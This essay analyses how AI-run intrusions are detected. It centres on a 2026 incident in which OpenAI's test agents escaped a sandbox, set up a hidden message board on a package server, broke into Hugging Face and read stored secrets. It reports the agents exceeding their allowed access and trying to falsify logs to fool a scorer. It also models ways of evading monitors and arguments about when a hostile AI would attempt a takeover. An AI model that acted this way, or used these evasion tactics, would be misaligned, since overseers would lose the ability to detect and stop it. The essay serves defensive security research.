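Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to AI software that separates real signals from everyday noise in the company's telemetry. The software flagged the agents' intrusion by connecting several weak signals.

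Suppose each suspicious event is twice as likely during an attack as during normal operation, and the odds of an attack start at one to 10,000. One such event raises the odds to only one to 5,000, which is too low to justify waking anyone. Fifteen independent events raise them to more than three to one, but only if the software recognizes that the events belong together. The events must also be independent, because a faulty program repeating the same error can produce 15 suspicious events too.

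Accounts differ on how well Hugging Face's software did this. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but the company failed to combine them or raise their severity during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the AI software connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, writes for SANS that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. All three accounts place the problem between collecting the telemetry and alerting a person who could act on it.

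The timing probably made this worse. The agents broke in on a Saturday and spread over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts hadn't always reached someone quickly, though the company doesn't say so directly.

### How long Hugging Face had

The company's disclosure doesn't say when the first useful alert came, but Hugging Face must have discovered the agents less than 58 hours after the first leak of secrets from one of its production servers. OpenAI dates that leak to 04:38 UTC on July 11, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' network access. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that detection took about three days, which is possible only if the count starts earlier, for example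 when the agents discovered exposed Hugging Face login credentials on July 10.

This was quicker than the median dwell times that Sophos and Mandiant report. But the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrative or similarly powerful access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They were then active for at least another 33 hours.

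The agents weren't especially fast at every stage, although Hugging Face describes the attack as running at "machine speed". They ran their first command on a production server at 16:07 on July 11 and had confirmed control of others by 17:58, nearly two hours later. Criminals take an average of 29 minutes to move from one machine to another, according to CrowdStrike's latest figure. The two measurements aren't fully comparable, since the agents took over the additional servers by repeating their original break-in. A responder alerted to the first command would have had several hours to limit the damage.

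The agents stood out for how many things they tried. According to Hugging Face, a capable human could have found the same flaws, which included excessive access rights and passwords that stayed valid for too long. noze reports that one shared account had administrator rights over several clusters because of a setup error. Better internal barriers might have stopped the agents there or forced them into more failed attempts.

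### When noise helps the intruder

Failures help defenders in the failed-attempt model, but Hugging Face also reported that thousands of failures hid the few actions that worked.

Both can be true because defenders first have to discover that an intruder is present, which any of its actions may reveal, and then have to discover what it has reached. Suppose 20 of the 7,677 actions on July 11 were the important successes, and analysts could examine 100 of that day's actions chosen at random. They would have about a 23% chance of seeing even one of the 20, although every action they examined would be the intruder's.

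Even after Hugging Face knew about the attack, it had trouble working out which of the code the agents left behind was malware. Some of it was test code that only looked malicious, and according to SANS, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell the difference. It also used AI to analyze the agents' logs, which took hours instead of days. The agents' noise therefore probably made them easier to discover but harder to remove.

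The Cloud Security Alliance, which published the review Lee helped write, also found the agents erratic. According to Mexico Business News, the Alliance found that they repeated finished tasks, issued incoherent commands and often failed to conceal their activity. This fits the laboratory evidence that current agents are noisy by default.

Lee concludes that defenders should use many more decoys, because agents can't easily tell real passwords and systems from fake ones. That probably depends on the agent, but these agents did tend to try everything. During a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, they read 956 stored secrets. If just one of those had been a fake that triggered an alert, it would almost certainly have exposed the agents. OpenAI has since begun adding decoys to its research systems.

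### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI noticed its agents misbehaving on four occasions between May and July. The table is based on its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Time from the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of the message board | 46 days before |
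| June 27 | An alert about a port sweep, which is a scan for ways to connect to other machines | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop | 14 days before |
| July 4–5 | The package server failed, and an alert followed | Staff took the server offline, found an administrator-level intrusion and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on July 7 | 6 days before |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

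Staff read the June 27 alert and understood much of what had happened, whereas the alerts at Target and Ireland's health service were ignored. They found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. Agents had also gained administrator access to the server the day before, but OpenAI doesn't suggest in its account that the responders knew this.

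OpenAI hasn't explained why the staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking had an innocent explanation. The first Triton shutdown also seemed to have an innocent explanation, but the one at OpenAI was partly correct, because the activity did come from the test. The staff's mistake was to assume that it would stay within the test.

The second alert came only after the agents had used the package server so heavily that it failed. This resembles the industrial cases in which a shutdown exposed the intruder. The response on July 5 was much stronger, but the people leading it didn't know what other staff had learned in May and June. They treated the event as an intrusion into one server. They fixed the flaw the agents had used, revoked the agents' access, and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. None of this dealt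 with the agents' tendency to look for another way out.

By July 8, the agents had internet access and a message board again. They sent an average of about nine messages or files a minute until July 13. OpenAI therefore had at least as much telemetry about the attack as Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI's telemetry was on a server that it ran and where it had already investigated an intrusion.

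The July 19 alert was about agents that had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. Some of these agents were powered by another unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents found material left by earlier ones and used it to create a new administrator credential. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading the 956 stored secrets, which included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. About an hour later, they gained full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI began shutting down the tests at 17:37 UTC, three minutes after an agent solved a challenge in the intended way.

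OpenAI's staff took too long to decide how serious the activity was, and they assessed each alert separately. A lack of weekend cover doesn't explain the delay, because all three alerts came on weekends and staff investigated each of them.

#### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, after the alert about its own systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some passwords and other credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026) calls this his favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

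During its investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and an account at another company that the agents used for storage. It knew about the break-in but not who had launched the agents. OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning but didn't know that they had broken into Hugging Face. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the theft and replaced the stolen credentials, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

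### Did the sandbox expose the agents?

OpenAI's three alerts support the first part of the claim about layered defense. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, so the agents had to work through the package server. This led to the port sweep, the outage and at least some of the unusual account activity. Agents with open internet access could have gone straight to Hugging Face, with less reason to do any of this.

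An unrelated research project offers a rough comparison. On May 26, its agents, which were allowed to use the web through a separate, controlled service, found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used some of them to set up a relay on the site. OpenAI reports no automatic alert about this. Because the agents had different tasks and used a different service, the comparison can't show how much the sandbox mattered, but it fits the idea that a more open route involves less detectable activity.

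The repairs of July 5 and 6 also created extra steps and failures for the agents, as advocates of hardening would expect. Before the repairs, many agents could write messages with credentials OpenAI had given them. Afterward, they needed a new flaw to reach the internet and a new way to leave messages. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed and left errors in the records, and some attempts to gain administrator rights failed on July 9. Yet the next alert OpenAI reported came 13 days after the repairs, when the Hugging Face intrusion was already over.

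This case is some of the best evidence for the first three links of the claim, and it also shows that they achieve little without the fourth. The barriers produced warnings two weeks and six days before the break-in. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in without a better sensor, by stopping the run on June 27 or by keeping the tests closed in July until it understood what the agents had been doing.

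### The AI provider as a layer of detection

A company that provides an AI model can sometimes read the reasoning behind an attack, while a victim sees only what reaches its network and has to guess the purpose. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and in this case some agents described their actions openly. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and considered that this was arguably unauthorized.

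OpenAI had software for monitoring such reasoning but had focused on its employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests like these. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI improved its methods with hindsight, so this isn't a fair test of how the monitoring would handle a new kind of misbehavior. OpenAI also had much earlier warnings than this, and they weren't enough.

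The change in what staff do after a warning may matter more. Under OpenAI's new rules, paged staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the warning is false. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so such a rule would have favored stopping the run. On July 19, a pause within 30 minutes would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The drawback is that false alarms will now interrupt real research.

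#### An espionage campaign that used Claude

The provider can also notice attacks that people launch deliberately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002 manipulated the company's model, Claude, into carrying out intrusions with minimal human oversight, not just advising on them. The group still had to deal with Claude's unreliable claims about its own results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

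Besides adding noise, as in the laboratory tests, such errors could help defenders by slowing the attack, because people have to check the results.

Anthropic disrupted the campaign, so the provider acted as a barrier as well as a detector. Its account is good evidence that a provider can catch an AI-run attack. But because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, the account is weak evidence about whether the targets would have caught the attack themselves. Anthropic also can't observe how attackers use other leading models, though it thinks they probably use them in similar ways.

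#### What providers can't see

Attackers can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where no provider sees the requests or the reasoning. Suppose victims detect 30% of AI-run intrusions in time, and providers independently detect 50% of those that use hosted models. If all intrusions used hosted models, victims and providers together would detect 65%. If 40% used open-weight models, they would detect 51%, and if all did, 30%. Better monitoring by providers could encourage attackers to switch to open-weight models, much as EDR may have encouraged some intruders to work from network appliances.

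A provider's safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyze the attack, the models refused much of the work, according to Forlini. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of the kind that also lets attackers avoid a provider's monitoring. Running it on its own machines kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company.

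### Intrusions that third parties found

The agents also used systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI confirmed that its models had accessed four accounts at four online services, and said it would notify the services' owners. One account was the open application hosted on Modal, which the agents broke into on July 9 and used for most of the campaign. They didn't compromise Modal's own platform. Another was the storage account that OpenAI and Hugging Face later found, at a service OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Both companies describe finding these accounts during their own investigations, and neither mentions a warning from the customers who owned them.

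Two other cases come from the security company Sysdig. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that on May 10, 2026, Sysdig's researchers observed an intrusion in which an AI agent seems to have handled everything after the initial break-in. The intrusion began with a data-analysis tool exposed to the internet and ended less than an hour later with the theft of a database. A defender who relied on someone reading alerts the next morning would have been too late to prevent the theft.

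In July, Sysdig said it had documented the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, by an agent it named Jadepuffer. According to Fortune (2026), Sysdig later found a version that targeted companies' trained AI models, which are expensive to replace. The review that Lee helped write instead calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first fully autonomous attack. The two may disagree about how much human involvement an autonomous attack can include, and their disagreement illustrates how hard it is to tell from outside whether an AI ran an attack.

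This difficulty also affects any count of who notices AI-run intrusions. A company that catches an intruder early may never learn that it was an AI agent, and would record an ordinary intrusion. AI providers know when their own models are involved, so the cases they find are more likely to appear in a table like this one. The table therefore shows who made the known discoveries, but it can't be used to estimate how likely each party is to make one.

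| Intrusion | Noticed by the victim | Noticed by the AI's operator or provider | Noticed by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, first, in less than 58 hours | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in | – |
| OpenAI's package server, May–July 2026 | OpenAI was both victim and operator | A team saw misuse about two weeks after the first message. Staff found the administrator-level intrusion after nine days | – |
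| Application hosted on Modal, July 2026 | No known discovery | OpenAI, during its investigation | Hugging Face, after about four days |
| Storage account at "Organization 1", July 2026 | No known discovery | OpenAI, after about ten days | Hugging Face, during its investigation |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | Not known | Anthropic, through the use of Claude | – |
| Database theft, May 2026 | Not known | No known discovery | Sysdig |
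| Jadepuffer ransomware, July 2026 | Not known | No known discovery | Sysdig |

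## How far the evidence carries over to a more capable AI attacker

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face failed at most of what they tried and did little to hide from defenders. A more capable attacker could fail less and hide better, so evidence about human intruders and current agents may not apply to it.

How much more capable the attacker is also matters. Investigators could probably still understand the actions of an agent somewhat better than today's. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a harder case, "superhuman strategies", which are plans that people couldn't have thought of themselves, or couldn't recognize as harmful while an AI was carrying them out. No known intrusion or test has involved an attacker like that, so claims about a vastly superior system are based only on argument.

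### Fewer mistakes, more copies

In the failed-attempt model, an intruder whose attempts succeed 10% of the time has a 4% chance of getting through five layers unnoticed. If 90% of its attempts succeed, the chance is 95%. Greater skill therefore removes most of the failures that defenders could notice, but an AI can also run many copies of itself, which adds some back. The table shows the chance that defenders notice none of the copies if each has to get through all five layers by itself. It assumes that defenders notice one failure in ten and, except in the last row, no successes.

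| Chance that a try succeeds | 1 copy | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 58% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.99, and defenders notice 1% of successes | 95% | 58% | 6% |

Fifty copies of an AI attacker with a 90% success rate are about as easy to notice as one clumsy intruder. At 99%, the fifty copies will probably escape notice. But if defenders also notice one in 100 successful actions, they cancel the attacker's entire gain from improving from 90% to 99%. Monitoring successful actions was already the best way to catch skilled people, and it is nearly the only way to catch an attacker that almost never fails.

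An attacker that wants to stay hidden could send one copy through the layers instead of fifty. That copy could then share its access with the rest, as the July agents did with stolen credentials.

Many failures can expose an attacker even if each is very hard to notice. If defenders have an independent 0.1% chance of noticing each of 5,000 failures, the chance that they notice none is only 0.7%. But suppose there is a 30% chance that they ignore this kind of failure, perhaps because it goes into a log nobody reads. The chance that they notice none is then about 30%, and more failures barely reduce it. Copies of one model probably make similar mistakes, so it is especially doubtful that the chances of noticing their failures are independent. The similarity can also help defenders, since a rule that recognizes one copy may find the others.

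### Shorter routes through the defenses

Hardening adds steps only if the attacker can't find a way around them. OpenAI warns that agents can combine software flaws, passwords and permissions into routes that defenders miss when they assess each weakness separately. If defenders have a 10% chance of detecting each step, they detect 65% of attackers who need ten steps but only 27% of those who find a three-step route.

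An attacker may also get the defender's own systems to carry out a step of the attack. In July, one agent replaced a trusted software image on OpenAI's package server with its own version. Any machine that requested the trusted image could then have run the agent's code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

OpenAI concludes that organizations need several overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and limiting damage, because agents would have to defeat all of them at once. The argument is sound if the controls are independent. An attacker with a 10% chance of getting past each of two independent controls has a 1% chance of getting past both. If the attacker also has a 5% chance of taking over a server that both controls rely on, and doing so defeats both, its chance rises to about 6%. OpenAI's package server was a similar shared weakness in July.

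"Simultaneously" is also too optimistic, because agents can spend days on the second control if nobody notices that the first has failed. Independent controls therefore help most when defeating one triggers an alert and someone responds before the next one fails.

### Attacks on the monitoring

A capable attacker could also target the telemetry. OpenAI says that when its agents tried to falsify records of their actions, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is encouraging, but those agents were trying to fool a scorer, and an attacker would have more reason to tamper with a security team's records.

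Suppose an attack takes ten steps, defenders have a 10% chance of detecting each, and the attacker disables the monitoring at the third. The chance of detecting at least one step falls from 65% to 27%, just as if the attacker had found a three-step route. But defenders can watch the monitoring system more closely than anything else. If they have a 50% chance of detecting that third step, the overall chance rises to 60%.

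Defenders can detect an attacker that has to interfere visibly with the monitoring, such as by stopping the logs. A far more capable AI might instead produce false records that look complete. Keeping copies of the logs on a separate system would make this harder, but only if the attacker couldn't reach that system too.

### Looking normal

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how outsiders using mostly public information might detect an AI operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of trace. They rate nonstop, inhumanly fast activity as low in value for detection because an AI can easily mimic a human pace.

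Their interviewees had more confidence in two other signs: an agent doing far more than its task requires, and an agent using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. The July attack fits both, since agents broke into a company mainly to learn how a test was scored. But these signs come from a lack of restraint, so an agent trying to hide could learn to avoid them. According to the study, nobody has validated its methods on a real case either.

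A patient attacker's weak signals are harder to connect. In the earlier example, the odds of an attack started at one in 10,000 and doubled with each suspicious event, so it took 15 events to make an attack likely. If an attacker causes only one such event a month and the organization deletes its records after 90 days, analysts can combine only about three. That raises the odds to about one in 1,250, which probably wouldn't justify an investigation.

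Attackers can also study the defenses in advance. Human attackers already test their tools against commercial security products, and an AI could do this much more thoroughly. But it would learn less about the private detection rules that an organization writes for itself, such as the one that exposed the theft of the US State Department's e-mail.

### Speed

The July agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so staff could have stopped them in time. If a later agent took 13 minutes, even OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for judging a warning would be too long.

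Faster attackers therefore push defenders toward automatic responses. OpenAI is working on software that would stop a test if the staff it pages don't respond quickly. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some research time, but automatically disconnecting a hospital's computers could harm patients. Faster attackers also would not reduce the false alarms that make companies turn off automatic responses.

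### What greater intelligence doesn't remove

Any attacker, however capable, has to learn how an unfamiliar network is arranged, but it can do so without much activity that defenders could detect. The July agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and an intruder can learn a lot from files like these that it would otherwise have to scan for.

Decoys rely on the same ignorance. If a fake account looks identical to a real one in every way an intruder can check, a more intelligent intruder is no better at telling them apart. But decoys work less well against intruders who are selective about which accounts they use, and a more capable attacker would probably need fewer accounts and check them more carefully.

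Physical processes are also hard to rehearse. Human intruders made mistakes with the equipment in both Ukraine and Saudi Arabia. A better attacker could practice on similar equipment or build a simulation, but it might not know about a worn valve or an undocumented repair at the real plant, so the attack may be the first full test. It is unknown how much a vastly more capable system could reduce this uncertainty by calculation.

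Physical effects can also leave evidence that no computer intruder can delete. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies this idea to biological weapons. It argues that cleaner air, faster quarantine and other measures could together reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. It also argues that with enough real-time sequencing of viruses, the idea that a weapon could spread around the world without setting off alarms becomes "very suspect". These are arguments for layers that both stop and reveal an attack, but most of these layers don't exist yet at the necessary scale.

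Finally, an AI has to run on computers, and Bollinger and colleagues consider these the most reliable place to look, because a few cloud providers do most of the computing for the most capable models. Providers could notice unexplained use even if the victim noticed nothing. But outsiders can see much less of an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own machines, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that the opportunity for this kind of detection may be closing.

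### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use AI as well, and they have some advantages. They can give it full documentation of the network, let it attack their own systems safely, and place monitors where an intruder can't see them.

OpenAI plans to do much of this. Besides its new decoys, it is adding automated tests of whether its controls still work, and is moving toward having AI agents attack its systems continuously. It also reports that an existing safeguard, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it tested. These results are preliminary and come from replaying an attack by agents that weren't trying to get past the reviewer.

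Even defenders who find most flaws first would still need to detect what an attacker does once inside. Suppose a network has 20 serious flaws and the defenders' AI has an independent 90% chance of finding each one before the attacker does. It would find all 20 only about 12% of the time, so an equally capable attacker would often still have a way in.

The balance could be much worse for defenders against a vastly superior system. Carlsmith expects that blocking its options would require superhuman help from AI systems that people could trust. He considers it extremely risky to rely on untrusted AI, since it might leave weaknesses on purpose. He sees more promise in restricting AI systems that are not yet superintelligent and using their help to prepare for stronger ones. But he thinks partial success would be worthwhile even against a superintelligence, because making an attack harder can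 affect whether the AI attempts one.

### Would an AI attack before it could win?

Hardened targets would draw a hostile AI into an early, visible attempt only if it attacked before it was strong enough to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the most dangerous systems wouldn't do this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." In their view, an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down. They think any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

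Others share this expectation. According to *AI could defeat all of us combined*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that would not attempt a takeover that people could detect and stop. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might first spend years or decades gathering resources and influence. But a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book calls their central thesis unproven, partly because, before the first superhuman AI exists, they can't settle what will happen.

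#### Overconfident attackers

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), the blogger titotal argues that weaker AIs would give plenty of warning in that period. In titotal's simplest simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how long they must prepare before attacking. The estimates average ten years, which is the correct answer, with a standard deviation of two years. Each AI attacks once its own estimated time has passed. The first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years, because the most overconfident AI attacks first.

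With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three, the first attack has a reasonable chance of not coming too early. titotal acknowledges that the argument would also fail if one AI went from harmless to unstoppable very quickly.

The simulation treats the AIs' errors as independent, which is unlikely if many are copies of the same model. If they share three-quarters of the variance in their estimates, the average time of the first attack rises from about 3.5 years to 6.8. If all 1,000 make exactly the same estimate, they give no more warning than one AI would.

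titotal doesn't use this simulation to study hardening, but it is easy to add. Suppose better defenses double both the preparation an attacker needs and the errors in the estimates. The first attack then comes after about seven years on average instead of 3.5, and the attacker is 13 years short of ready instead of 6.5. Hardening in this model makes the first attempt later and less likely to succeed. If the defenders keep the improvements secret, the attack still comes after about 3.5 years, but the attacker is now 16.5 years short. Hidden defenses are therefore better for catching an overconfident attacker, while visible ones are better for putting it off.

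Very strong defenses could remove the warning that a premature attack gives. In another of titotal's simulations, developers release new AIs over 50 years, and the preparation time an AI needs falls from 100 years to one. The early AIs are still preparing when a later one arrives that can win, so the first attack is well prepared. If the preparation time starts at 70 years, the first attack is premature again.

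#### Impatient attackers

*Can the AI afford to wait?* gives a different reason for early attempts. Developers keep retraining and replacing their models, so an AI that waits may lose its goals or its chance to act. *Preparing for a warning shot* similarly suggests that a model in this position might make clumsy or partial attempts.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of succeeding if it attacks now and would have a 30% chance next year. If it cares only about success, it should wait if its chance of surviving the year with its goals intact is above one in six. Now suppose hardening reduces its chances of success to 1% now and 20% next year, because defenses work better against the weaker version. Hardening then makes waiting more attractive, since the AI should wait if its chance of surviving is above one in 20.

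The result reverses if the AI expects defenses to improve faster than its own abilities do. If its chance of success is 5% now and 4% next year, it gains nothing by waiting, even if it is certain to survive. The strongest argument for hardening targets to force early attempts is therefore that an AI would expect targets to become much harder soon. titotal makes the related point that one failed attack might prompt others by AIs that expect a security crackdown.

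Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* raised two objections in the comments. One reader expected an AI with a real chance of taking over to behave quite rationally, though weaker ones might act recklessly before then. That fits titotal's argument, which needs only a few reckless AIs. Another pointed out that an AI too weak to win could try to trade, persuade people or seek legal rights instead of attacking. This is a more serious problem for the argument, because an AI with better options may never make an attempt that people can detect.

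#### What the July attack adds

The July attack is some evidence that blocking an AI's intended route can push it into conspicuous behavior. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, although these made up 22% of the test. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to use the board. But the agents had to finish a task in a limited run, so they had little to gain by waiting. An AI with long-term plans could respond to the same obstacles by doing nothing.

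Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack with METR, takes it as a warning that later agents may be harder to catch. She says these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky but could easily have been sneakier if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. The openness of the agents' messages supports her claim that they weren't trying hard. She thinks agents will probably be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months of the investigation, and she isn't sure there will be another warning this clear. Her six-month estimate is a forecast, and even if agents become capable of such an operation, they might not attempt one or manage to keep it hidden.

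An early attempt also helps only if people take it seriously. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how people correctly dismiss the first alarms as premature, then dismiss later ones because they have already decided that such alarms are foolish. The effect is named after a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. titotal instead expects a series of increasingly serious attacks to produce strong support for restrictions. OpenAI reacted in both ways. Its staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, but on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack.
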